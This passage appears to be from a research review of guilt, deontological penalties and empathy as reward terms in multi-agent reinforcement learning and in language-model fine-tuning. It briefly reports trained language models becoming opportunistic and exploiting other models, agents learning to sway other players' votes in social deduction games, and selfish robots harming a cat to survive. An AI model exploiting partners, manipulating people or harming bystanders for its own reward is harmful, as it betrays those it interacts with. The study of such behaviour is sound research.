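| One defects on a cooperator | 5, 0 | θ is at least 1/4 |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | θ is at least 2/3 |

The middle row shows that two agents with the same aversion to guilt can settle into one exploiting the other. The defector expects 5, so the cooperator would leave it 4 short by defecting too. The cooperator expects 0, so the defector cannot disappoint it and has nothing to feel guilty about. Each agent then receives the payoff it expected, which confirms its expectation.

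Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove two general results that apply to this table. If the players move simultaneously and there is no chance involved, every pure-strategy equilibrium of the material game remains an equilibrium however strong the guilt, because nobody is let down when everyone gets what they expected. They also prove that strong enough guilt can make any outcome an equilibrium if no other outcome gives every player at least as much. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but so does exploitation, since every other outcome gives the exploiter less than 5.

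Guilt can remove a bad equilibrium when the players take turns to move. Suppose both players expect mutual defection, but the first one cooperates. A second player with θ above 2 will then cooperate too, because leaving the first with 0 instead of the expected 1 would give it a guilt penalty of more than 2 points. The first player does better to cooperate if it foresees this, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, although exploitation by a selfish first player still is.

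The starting point also matters for learners. If both agents choose at random and expect each other to, each expects an average payoff of 2.25. On average, defecting then earns an agent 1.5 points more than cooperating but leaves its partner 1.75 points short of what it expected, so the pair moves towards cooperation if θ is above about 0.86. Guilt aversion adds no penalty for being exploited, whereas in inequity aversion that penalty pushes the pair towards defection.

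### From beliefs to a reward

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a learning algorithm for the Stag Hunt. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others think. In these agents it consists of two stored probabilities. The zero-order belief is the agent's probability that its partner's policy is cooperative. The first-order belief is its estimate of the probability that the partner assigns to the agent's own policy being cooperative. (Each of these names is one order lower than the economists' name for the same thing.)

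After every episode, each agent learns whether its own policy and its partner's counted as cooperative, and then goes through five steps:

1. It predicts its partner's policy. Using its first-order belief, it works out which policy would have earned a selfish partner more.
2. It updates its confidence in this kind of prediction, *c* ← (1 − λ)*c* + λ·(1 if the prediction was right, 0 if not), where λ is a learning rate.
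3. It moves its zero-order belief a fraction *c* of the way towards the prediction, and its first-order belief the same fraction towards what it actually did itself.
4. It computes the payoff its partner expected, φ, by averaging the partner's four possible payoffs with the two beliefs as weights.
5. It subtracts θ·max(φ − R_j, 0) from its material payoff and learns from the result.

In the table version of the game, the last step moves the stored value of the chosen action towards the new reward plus a discounted estimate of future payoff. In larger games, the agents use PPO.

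This penalty leaves out the subtraction in the original definition, so it also applies to disappointment the agent couldn't have prevented. For example, if a hare hunter expected 35, the most it can get is 30, when the other agent hunts stag. The stag hunter still receives a penalty of 5θ. This doesn't change which action is best, but it makes the reward noisier.

The order of the steps has a larger effect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg measure the let-down against what the other player expected before play, whereas these agents update their beliefs before measuring it. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt, with the same payoffs as before, both beliefs start at 1/2, *c* at 0.5 and λ at 0.2. Before play, φ is 22.5. If both agents then hunt hare, the prediction was right, so *c* rises to 0.6 and both beliefs fall to 0.2, which lowers φ to 19.2. The partner got 20, so the agent incurs no penalty. Against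 the original 22.5, the let-down would have been 2.5. By hunting hare, an agent can therefore lower the expectation used to calculate its penalty.

### The threshold in the Stag Hunt

Nguyen and colleagues derived a condition under which hunting stag is best whatever the partner does. Against a fellow stag hunter it already is, and guilt only widens the margin. Against a hare hunter, the comparison for an expectation between 20 and 30 is:

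- hunting stag: 0, with no let-down, since the partner gets 30
- hunting hare: 20 − θ(φ − 20), since the partner gets 20

Stag is better if θ is above 20/(φ − 20). If the expectation φ is 25, θ must exceed 4. Once φ passes 30, the threshold stays at 2, because any further disappointment occurs whichever action the agent chooses. Nguyen and colleagues used θ = 200 in their experiments with these payoffs, and at that weight any expectation above 20.1 makes stag better.

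They conclude that guilt can turn a game with two pure equilibria into one whose only equilibrium is for both agents to hunt stag. This holds only if φ stays fixed. If both agents keep hunting hare and their beliefs adjust to match, each expects 20 and gets 20, so the penalty disappears and hunting hare together is an equilibrium again, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg's result requires.

Guilt therefore helps here by changing which outcome the agents learn, although the bad outcome remains possible. A small weight is enough. Two agents that start by choosing at random, with φ at 22.5, get 20 on average from stag and 25 − 12.5θ from hare, so they move towards stag once θ is above 0.4. A weight of 200 is far larger than this. With that weight, an agent that leaves a stag hunter with nothing when the hunter expected 20 loses 4,000 points, in a game where the best payoff is 40. If beliefs match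 behaviour, hunting stag is then the better choice as soon as the partner does so about one time in 200.

### The experiments

In the matrix experiment, Nguyen and colleagues varied both players' initial probabilities of cooperating and let each pair play for 500 steps. Agents that updated their first-order belief cooperated more than agents whose belief stayed fixed, especially when both players had started with a low probability of cooperating. This is evidence that tracking the partner's expectations helps a guilt-averse agent cooperate. The experiment doesn't show how much guilt is needed, because all the agents had the same very large guilt weight (θ = 200).

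The group experiment used milder payoffs: 5 each for hunting stag together, 2 each for hunting hare, and, when the two chose differently, 4 for the hare hunter and 1 for the stag hunter. In groups of 10 to 100, agents met in random pairs for 5,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the pairs' joint reward over the last 100. Groups of guilt-averse agents did better than groups of Pavlov agents. A Pavlov agent becomes more likely to hunt stag after a round in which both players made the same choice, and less likely otherwise. In small groups, a single guilt-averse agent among Pavlov agents raised the joint reward. Agents that had beliefs but no guilt fell behind in large groups because they converged more slowly.

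The differences were modest, though. The plotted rewards lie between about 8.8 and the maximum of 10, so at least three quarters of pairs hunted stag together even in the worst groups. These payoffs also make cooperation easier to reach, because a selfish agent prefers stag once its partner's probability of hunting it passes 1/2, rather than 2/3.

The third experiment put two agents on a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. Catching the stag together paid 4 each, and catching hares at the same time paid 2 each. An agent that caught a hare alone got 3 and left its partner with 0. These are the usual Stag Hunt payoffs divided by ten. Nguyen and colleagues trained four kinds of agent for 10,000 episodes from two starting positions:

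| Agents | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Did not learn to cooperate | Soon learned to catch hares alone |
| Inequity-averse | Cooperated | Cooperated, but learned more slowly than guilt-averse agents |
| Guilt-averse, fixed first-order belief | Cooperated | Cooperated sooner |
| Guilt-averse, updated first-order belief | Cooperated | Cooperated soonest |

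Starting near the hares is the harder test because the agents find the safe reward first. Guilt's advantage over inequity aversion in this test is consistent with the small game, where two hare hunters incur no inequity penalty but do incur a guilt penalty as long as they expect something better.

Nguyen and colleagues also added guilt and beliefs to an existing exploration method in a game called Island. Two agents could collect treasures worth 10 each or attack a dangerous beast worth 300, which they killed faster together. The additions helped the agents learn to attack the beast jointly, and team performance improved in a version with four agents. Because the researchers added beliefs and guilt together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

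### Labels, known payoffs and guilt towards defectors

The method assumes that somebody labels each policy as cooperative or not and tells both agents. This is easy on the grid, because what an agent catches reveals its policy. In Island, an agent counted as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once in an episode, so an agent that struck one blow and then left to collect treasure got the same label as one that fought to the end. Cleanup and Harvest would need a similar cut-off, and the agents' guilt would depend on where the designer set it.

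The agents must also know what their partner earns under every combination of policies, including combinations that haven't occurred. Inequity-averse agents need to observe only the rewards that others actually receive. An agent that overestimated its partner's payoffs could feel guilty about a shortfall that didn't exist.

Finally, the penalty does not depend on how the partner behaved. In the Stag Hunt, an agent with θ above 4 whose partner expects 25 prefers to hunt stag alone, as does an agent with a large social weight, even though the partner has also let it down by hunting hare. A partner can exploit such an agent, and could do so in another way if it could influence what the agent believes the partner expects.

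Reciprocity models avoid this by making a player's concern for another depend on how the other treats it. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyse, a player's utility includes a weight times the product of the two players' kindness to each other. Kindness is positive if a player gives the other more than the midpoint of what it could have given, and negative if it gives less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when this weight is above 4/9. Against a defector, however, reciprocity increases the incentive to defect, because the product of two negative kindness values is positive.

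Kwiatkowska and colleagues also built a solver for psychological games, which could in principle check whether cooperation is an equilibrium. In each state, it has to search every combination of the sets of actions that the players might use, and with five players and eight actions each there are about a trillion combinations. In games with several stages, it allows payoffs to depend only on beliefs about actions in the current state, so it can't model guilt about disappointing an expectation formed at the start of an episode.

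Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions separately. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict one another's beliefs and rewarded them for accuracy, but didn't use the predictions to compute a guilt penalty. Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, trained agents to predict others from their own partial observations and rewarded each agent for keeping others in view, especially when its predictions were poor or its returns had fallen. Their rewards didn't include guilt either. Mohamed and colleagues removed the need to observe other agents' rewards, but for social reward terms other than guilt.

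### A guilt weight taken from people

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, dropped the labels and let only the agent that makes a choice incur guilt. Two agents take turns choosing for both of them between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely results. If the chooser takes the lottery, each agent draws its own result. If the partner draws the low one, the chooser loses θ times the gap between that result and the lottery's average. The penalty involves no beliefs, because the partner's expectation is always that average.

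To set θ, Mehta and Shah used data on 40 people who had made similar choices and repeatedly rated their happiness. They compared how much participants' happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the participant had made the choice with how much it fell when the partner had made it. The difference gave a weight of 1.118.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
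| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People | 48% |

The match is close, but the human data barely constrain the weight. Its standard error was 7.39, so the data are compatible with values from about −13 to 16, and the estimate did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.44). The units also differ, since the human data give points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents' weight multiplies points of payoff. Mehta and Shah also trained each group only once. Finally, people may choose the safe option partly because they dislike risk to themselves, which the agents had no reason to do. Fitting the overall rate with guilt alone may therefore attribute too much to guilt.

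The lottery is also not a social dilemma, since the partner has nothing to decide. It illustrates a drawback of guilt aversion that Battigalli and Dufwenberg had already identified. In their example, Ann can give Bob a safe 5 dollars or an even chance of 0 or 12. If Bob expects her to choose the gamble, he expects 6 dollars on average. His disappointment would then average 3 dollars under the gamble, because half the time he would get nothing, but only 1 dollar under the safe payment. Ann has nothing at stake herself, so any positive θ makes her choose the safe payment, even though it gives Bob less on average.

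It is also uncertain how far people's generosity follows others' expectations. Studies that ask people what they think a partner expects have usually found that they give more when they think the partner expects more. But this could be because generous people assume that others expect generosity. *Testing guilt aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by telling people what their partners had said they expected, and found almost no correlation with generosity in three experiments. However, disclosing partners' expectations may itself affect the result. *A Note on Testing Guilt Aversion* compared disclosure with two other methods and found that it made people much kinder to partners with low expectations, by 43 to 65 percentage points when the partner expected nothing.

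Some people may also respond to expectations in the opposite direction. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2018), in *Guilt averse or reciprocal?*, point out that a guilt-averse player should return more to a sender who expected more, while a reciprocal player should return less, because sending money is less generous when the sender expects a large return. A group containing both kinds of people could therefore show no correlation between expectations and returns, even if everyone in it cared about expectations.

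## Guilt as a penalty after defecting or doing harm

Guilt can also depend on what an agent did, regardless of what its partner expected. The social term then subtracts reward after the agent defects or does harm, either a fixed number of points or an amount that grows with the harm. This is much easier to program than guilt aversion because it requires no beliefs about beliefs, and models of guilt in evolving populations often use a similar penalty. The designer still has to decide which acts count as wrong, and that decision largely determines whom the agent will cooperate with.

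### Which defections to penalise

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could lose ξ points only when it defects on a cooperator, or every time it defects. It could instead lose *h* points for each point by which its defection lowers the partner's payoff. The table shows how large each penalty must be to change the game.

| Penalty | Greed disappears | Fear disappears | A pair that starts at random moves towards cooperation |
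|---|---|---|---|
| ξ for defecting on a cooperator | ξ > 2 | Never | ξ > 3 |
| ξ for every defection | ξ > 2 | ξ > 1 | ξ > 1.5 |
| *h* per point of harm | h > 2/3 | h > 1/4 | h > 3/7 |

The penalty ξ for defecting on a cooperator works like the made-up social term in the first section. Above 2 points, it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium but leaves the agent free to defect on defectors. The agent then cooperates only if it thinks the other agent will cooperate with a probability above 1/(ξ − 1).

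As the penalty for every defection grows, it removes fear (the motive to defect against a defector) before greed (the motive to defect against a cooperator). A penalty between 1 and 2 points turns the game into Chicken, in which one agent may end up cooperating while the other defects. Above 2 points, the agent cooperates with anybody, so others can exploit it.

If guilt is proportional to harm, the penalty for defecting is larger when the partner is defecting too. A cooperating partner loses 3 points (getting 0 instead of 3), while a defecting partner loses 4 (getting 1 instead of 5). Guilt over all harm, deserved or not, produces exactly the same choices as linear concern for the partner with a social weight of h/(1 + h), where h is the guilt per point of harm. Its two thresholds correspond to the familiar weights of 0.4 and 0.2.

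In the Stag Hunt, two agents that start by choosing at random move towards hunting stag if the penalty for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag is more than 10 points, though hunting hare together remains an equilibrium. If the penalty applies to every hare hunt, 5 points are enough to move the pair towards stag, and above 20 points an agent prefers to hunt stag even when its partner hunts hare.

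### Judging a partner by its last move

When players move simultaneously, an agent can't know whether it is about to defect against a cooperator. In a repeated game, a designer can avoid this problem by penalising defection against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, since the agent already knows that move.

Suppose an agent considers only the current round and receives its material payoff minus this penalty, with ξ above 2. After its partner has cooperated, cooperating is better whatever the partner does next, since 3 > 5 − ξ and 0 > 1 − ξ. After its partner has defected, no penalty applies and defecting is better. The agent therefore copies its partner's last move, which is tit-for-tat. A partner that always defects can exploit it once, for 5 points, and then gets 1 point per round. As is usual with tit-for-tat, if one of two such agents defects by accident, they take turns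 exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) used this rule with a penalty of 5, but made the penalty the agent's entire reward, so its own payoff in the game didn't count. They called this agent Deontological, after moral theories that judge acts by rules, and compared it with agents based on other moral theories. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 2. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1.

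| Agent | Reward in each round | Result with a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Exploited in every run |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated last round, otherwise 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Virtue-equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs as a share of their sum | Mutual defection in every run |
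| Virtue-mixed | Average of the equality and kindness rewards, with kindness scaled to 1 | Exploited in every run |

Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. The agents used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state. Here, the state was the two players' last moves. The agents acted at random at first and gradually stopped exploring. The four agents that selfish learners exploited always cooperated with one another.

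Rewarding kindness is equivalent to penalizing every defection, because subtracting 5 from all of the agent's rewards would not change its choices. The kindness agent was exploited, as the thresholds predict. The mixed agent's equality motive might have protected it, but when equality and kindness have equal weight, the agent gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and only 0.5 for defecting. Tennant and colleagues found that the mixed agent became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

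It is more surprising that the Deontological agent is exploited, since its rule permits defecting against a defector. The published reward explains this. It never penalizes cooperating, so the stored value of cooperating stays at 0 in every state. After a partner has defected, it doesn't penalize defecting either, so the stored value of defecting is also 0. The two actions tie, so the program's way of breaking ties must have decided the outcome. Adding the game payoff to the agent's reward would have broken the tie and given the agent a reason to protect itself.

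The equality agent earns the full reward whether both players cooperate or both defect. Pairs of equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time. Against the other moral agents, equality agents were still exploiting their partner in 15 to 20 per cent of runs when training ended. With much longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate.

Tennant and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt and a version of Chicken. In Chicken, selfish learners exploited the reliable cooperators in 56 to 57 per cent of runs and cooperated with them in most of the others, even though exploiting them paid more. In the Stag Hunt, selfish learners defected against the reliable cooperators in up to 43 per cent of runs, even though cooperating paid more. In both games, cooperating and defecting each average 3 points against a partner that moves at random, as all partners did early in training. Many selfish learners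 probably settled on an action during that period and then explored too little to correct it. These percentages therefore depend on the learning schedule as well as the incentives.

### Choosing defectors as partners

In a larger group, an agent can often choose whom to deal with, which should help cooperators avoid defectors. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested this with populations of 16. In every episode, each agent saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while an agent that defected against a cooperator got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The populations included selfish, Utilitarian, Deontological, equality and kindness agents, plus four antisocial types with the opposite motives, such as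 a reward for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. It trained for 30,000 episodes, and the experiment was repeated 20 times.

Populations with a Utilitarian or kindness majority reached about 70 per cent cooperation. With a Deontological majority, cooperation reached only 60 per cent, even though the Deontological agents themselves almost always cooperated. They tended to choose antisocial partners, who then defected on them. Over all of training, they earned less in the game than any other type, while the antisocial agents in their population did especially well.

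Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent that loses points only for defecting on a cooperator is safest with a defector, because it can't break the rule with that partner. The incentive to prefer defectors was tiny. Agents made a random move 5 per cent of the time when playing, so a Deontological agent that always meant to cooperate still defected in about 2.5 per cent of its games. At 5 points per defection, it lost an average of 0.125 points per game with a cooperative partner and nothing with a defector. The difference would have been larger early in training, when the agents defected more often.

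Nothing outweighed this incentive, because the agent's material losses didn't count toward its reward. If they had, a partner that cooperated would have been worth about 3 points more to the agent than one that defected. The self-defeating choice of partners therefore comes from using the penalty as the whole reward, and is weak evidence against penalties added to a material payoff. Smaller penalties made little difference to the results, as expected when the agent has no other reward to weigh them against.

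The selfish agents' cooperation also depended on the population. Where equality agents were the majority, selfish agents cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the equality agents did. Among Utilitarians, who cooperated reliably, selfish agents cooperated only 10 per cent of the time, apparently because they had less reason to cooperate with partners who would cooperate regardless.

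### Fine-tuning a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the same rewards to a language model, this time testing the penalty both alone and combined with the game payoff. Developers usually train values into such models using people's ratings of their answers, which leaves the values implicit. A reward written as a formula makes them explicit, but it only works where a program can recognise the relevant acts.

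The researchers used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. In each prompt, they gave the model a payoff table and both players' last moves, and asked it to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). They left out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" so that the model would be less likely to repeat what its training data said about the game. The payoffs were the same as in the population study. The model lost 3 points for defecting after its partner had cooperated, and 6 points for any answer other than the two labels. The researchers trained it with PPO for 1,000 episodes, with five runs for each reward.

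| Reward | Behaviour learned against a tit-for-tat partner |
|---|---|
| Game payoff | Defected |
| Penalty alone | Almost never defected after cooperation, and mostly cooperated |
| Sum of both payoffs | Cooperated |
| Game payoff and penalty | Avoided defecting after cooperation, but cooperated and defected equally often overall |

Tennant and colleagues describe always defecting as an equilibrium strategy against tit-for-tat. But a player that cares about later rounds does better by cooperating, since steady cooperation earns 3 points per round and steady defection soon earns only 1. Always defecting is the best response only if each round counts separately, which suggests that the training credited each answer with little more than its immediate reward.

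By the argument given earlier, adding this penalty to the game payoff should lead a learner of that kind to play tit-for-tat, and with these payoffs any penalty above 1 is enough. Two tit-for-tat players who start from random moves either keep repeating the same action or alternate, so they cooperate half the time on average. The observed behaviour fits this closely. The combined reward is therefore the most promising of the four for an agent that may meet defectors, although it left many pairs stuck in conflicts that a more forgiving agent could have ended.

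The prompt asked the model which action would get it the highest score. Models trained on the penalty or on the sum of payoffs learned to cooperate even though this prompt encouraged self-interest. Results were similar when two models trained against each other, with slightly more defection under the sum of payoffs and the combined reward.

The researchers also trained models on a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, but during training it didn't reach the level of models that had received the moral reward from the start. In later tests the two groups played in broadly similar ways, though the models first trained on the selfish reward did somewhat worse by both moral standards.

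### Did the model learn a principle?

To test transfer, Tennant and colleagues had the trained models play four new games against a partner that moved at random, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4". Models trained on the penalty alone almost never defected after the partner cooperated in any of the four games. After the partner defected, they mostly defected too, although they had tended to cooperate during training. The penalty doesn't apply after a partner's defection, so training didn't penalise either choice.

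The Utilitarian models did less well. In one of the new games, each player gets 1 point if both choose the action labelled cooperation and 4 if both choose the action labelled defection, so mutual defection gives the largest total. The models still cooperated. They had learned to cooperate, which maximises the total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than to maximise the total in whatever game they were playing.

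The penalty transfers better partly because it is defined only by labels and past moves, so a model can avoid it in a new game without using the payoffs. In all these tests, the label for cooperation also had the lower number and came first in the payoff table. A model could therefore pass by learning not to choose the later label after its partner had chosen the earlier one.

Other tests suggest something like this happened. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse, because each kept choosing the label it had learned. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the table, the selfish model chose cooperation as often as it had chosen defection before. Most models coped when the researchers reversed only one or the other.

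The models carried some of their trained behaviour into prompts written as ordinary text. When the prompt described the payoffs in sentences, their choices hardly changed. When it gave no payoffs and offered a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone, their choices were closer to random but still leaned towards the behaviour they were trained on. Selfish behaviour also carried over. A model trained on game payoffs exploited its partner more often than chance, even when the prompt mentioned only a game and the partner's last move.

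The experiment can't show how much the training added to what instructions alone could achieve in a more capable model. The untrained model rarely gave an answer in the required form, and telling it in the prompt to behave morally didn't help.

### Other ways of training language models

Later projects have kept the aim of explicit values but changed the method. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) started from utility functions for a selfish player and a moral one, who gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The researchers calculated what each player would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma with moves in turn, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate those decisions, which avoids trial and error. However, the calculations assumed fixed beliefs about how the other player would behave, so the examples don't teach a model to revise its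 behaviour when a partner behaves differently than assumed.

An and Du, in *MoralReason*, trained models to reason within a given moral framework, using 680 ambiguous moral scenarios that they extended with examples of such reasoning. They aimed for consistent decisions in scenarios outside the training data. Training the reasoning might avoid the dependence on labels seen in Gemma. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, proposed combining predefined rewards with reward models learned from data.

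Reinforcement learning can make a cooperative language model less cooperative unless training includes a social term or some other correction. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that models which initially tended to cooperate became opportunistic when trained in social dilemmas, and could exploit even advanced models. They corrected this with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that accounts for how the other agent learns but adds no guilt or concern for others. In three two-player dilemmas, one of which required negotiation in ordinary language, it raised collective payoffs while keeping the models robust against greedy partners. Models trained with a guilt penalty also need to be tested against greedy partners, who can exploit a model that always cooperates.

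*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also found that social behaviour depended on the details of the reward, in games where players hide their roles. Agents learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured the intended effect on those players. The same ability could serve cooperation or manipulation, depending on what the designer rewards.

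### Guilt for failing to help

An agent can also do wrong by failing to help. In 2024, Daniel Collins, Conor Houghton and Nirav Ajmeri introduced implicit responsibility, the tendency to help others without being told to when doing so involves very little sacrifice or risk. Collins (2025) summarises the method in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. The designer writes rules for when an agent becomes responsible for another's welfare and when it has failed in that responsibility. If an agent could have helped but didn't, it subtracts a penalty from its own reward. Collins compares this penalty to guilt or regret.

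If an agent loses *c* points by helping and ξ points by failing to help, it helps whenever ξ is greater than *c*. Requiring *c* to be small also limits exploitation, since the agent can't lose much from any single act of help. But a partner that constantly needs help could still take a lot in total.

Collins and colleagues tested the idea in a game where agents had to forage to survive. They chose settings in which sharing food strategically left each agent better off than either pure selfishness or pure altruism. Agents with the penalty learned the best cooperative strategy from less experience than ordinary learners. Since sharing was already in each agent's long-run interest, the penalty only had to help agents discover this. The experiment is evidence that guilt can speed up learning, but testing whether it can overcome a lasting temptation to free-ride would require different settings.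 Collins planned to vary the settings and to replace the hand-written rules, which apply to only one environment, with a general measure of how much influence an agent has over future events.

### Setting the size of the penalty

The researchers chose the penalty in all but one of these studies. For their shared lottery, Mehta and Shah instead took a guilt weight of 1.118 from people's happiness ratings. Their agents chose the safe option almost as often as people did, but the weight had a standard error of 7.39.

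The low result was typically about 15 points below the lottery's average and came up half the time, so the weight of 1.118 gives an average penalty of about 8.4 points for choosing the lottery. An agent that maximizes its average reward will therefore take the safe payoff whenever it is within 8.4 points of the lottery's average. If the weight were one standard error higher, the average penalty would be about 64 points, in a game where each player earned around 17 points per round, and the agents would always choose the safe payoff. At one standard error lower, the weight is negative, and the agents would be rewarded for their partner's bad luck.

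The result is therefore mainly evidence that some weight near 1 reproduces the human rate in this lottery. Each weight had only one training run, so even the 6-percentage-point gap between the agents with weights of 1 and 1.118 may be due to chance.

Guilt also seems to have lowered the agents' material payoff by about 1.4, or 6 per cent, at the calibrated weight. Their total reward fell further, from 22.7 without guilt to 18.4, but these totals seem to include the guilt penalties, which came to 2.9. At a weight of 0.5, agents chose safely only 5 percentage points more often than selfish ones, yet their total was 2.3 lower, and their penalties added up to 2.1. At the calibrated weight, the gap between the two players' rewards shrank from 2.5 to 1.6, though part of that gap may also reflect the penalties.

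The lottery isn't a social dilemma, so a weight fitted to it can't be compared with the thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The participants also made choices for themselves alone, so their data could at least show how much of their caution comes from a dislike of risk instead of guilt.

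## Empathic learners that infer what others value

To use any of the social terms above, an agent needs either the other agents' rewards or a designer's list of wrong acts. A robot that shares a room with a cat can see where the cat is and what the cat does, but it receives no measure of how the cat is faring, and a designer can't foresee every way the robot might hurt it. Some researchers have tried to use empathy instead. In most of their work only one agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies, so they don't return kindness or learn to exploit it. The main questions are how much harm the learner does and what it gives up to avoid doing more.

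### Understanding and caring

Cognitive empathy means estimating how another agent is faring. Motivational empathy means caring about that and acting on it. The weighted objective from earlier shows how they fit together, if R̂_j is the learner's estimate of the other agent's return:

u_i = (1 − w)·R_i + w·R̂_j

To avoid harming someone whose rewards it can't see, a learner needs both cognitive empathy, which supplies the estimate R̂_j, and motivational empathy, which supplies the social weight *w*. Even a perfect estimate doesn't affect the learner's actions if *w* is zero, and a larger *w* doesn't make the learner more careful if the estimate never changes with those actions.

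An agent can also use an accurate estimate of what others value to harm them. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Be Considerate* that a designer could set the weight on others so that an agent deliberately makes them worse off. People who understand others don't always treat them kindly either, and Malbois (2023) discusses why sympathy is more closely related to altruistic behaviour than empathy is.

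### Trading places in imagination

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based their method on the golden rule of treating others as one would like to be treated. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. Their agent, Empathic DQN, has one network for its own return, Q, and another, Q_emp, that also takes the other agent into account. It learns as follows:

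1. It takes the action with the highest Q_emp, apart from occasional random moves.
2. It receives its reward *r*, sees the new state *s′*, and moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), as a selfish learner would.
3. It constructs an imagined state *s̃′* in which it and the other agent have swapped places.
4. It uses its own network to work out max Q(s̃′, a′), the return it would expect in the other's position.
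5. It moves Q_emp(s, a) towards a weighted average of the two results:

(1 − w)·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)] + w·γ·max Q(s̃′, a′)

Bussmann and colleagues set the agent's selfishness, which is 1 − *w*. Steps 3 and 4 are the cognitive part and step 5 is the motivational part.

Suppose a robot could run over a cat that might otherwise hurt it. The robot expects a return of 80 with the cat around and 100 with the cat gone. Using its own network, it also values the cat's position at 80, or at 0 if the cat is hurt. If the robot's objective gives weight *w* to the cat's value and 1 − *w* to its own return, running the cat over adds 20(1 − *w*) and subtracts 80*w*, so the robot does it only if *w* is below 0.2. The robot has to learn from its own injuries that being hurt is bad, because otherwise it would have no reason to spare the cat.

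The update in step 5 takes both of the values it uses for the future from the selfish network Q. The agent therefore considers how its next move affects the other agent, but not any help it could give several moves later. This is enough to avoid a collision, but it gives the agent no reason to walk a long way to help someone.

### The robot, the cat and the batteries

The first experiment put a robot and a randomly moving cat in a small grid world. The robot earned 1 point for each step it kept operating, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while a harmed cat disappeared from the room. Bussmann and colleagues trained each kind of robot five times. The kinds included an ordinary DQN and one that lost 100 points for harming the cat.

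Robots with a higher social weight harmed the cat less often, but they also survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly. The cat was the only danger in the room, and the selfish robots made themselves safer by getting rid of it. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming it. The learning curves show the direction of this tradeoff more clearly than its size. The 100-point penalty also reduced harm, so the advantage of Empathic DQN is that designers don't have to anticipate the harm to the cat.

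In the second experiment, a robot and a randomly moving person could collect nine batteries. Each collector earned 1 point for their first battery and 0.1 less for each successive one. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points and leave the person with nothing. If the robot took five and the person four, they would earn 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. Robots with a higher social weight w took fewer batteries. The rewards were most equal at w = 1/2, and at w = 3/4 the robot collected fewer batteries than the person.

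The robot's estimate was somewhat too optimistic because it measured what the robot itself could earn in the person's position, while a person who wanders at random will leave many batteries uncollected. The method also relied on hand-written code to swap the two agents, even when the cat or the person was out of the robot's sight. It considered only one other agent at a time.

### When others want something else

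Empathic DQN assumes that others value what the learner values. This is reasonable for physical damage, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat.

Empathic DQN can fail when agents are rewarded for different things. In an example from *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023), one agent is rewarded for green pellets and another for red ones. Suppose the first is an Empathic DQN learner, and each agent earns 10 points per pellet of its colour. When the learner imagines itself in the other's place, it still values green pellets. It may therefore leave a green pellet, giving up 10 points without helping the other agent. It will also trample red pellets freely, although the other agent loses 10 points each time. Raising *w* makes the learner give up more green pellets without protecting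 any red ones.

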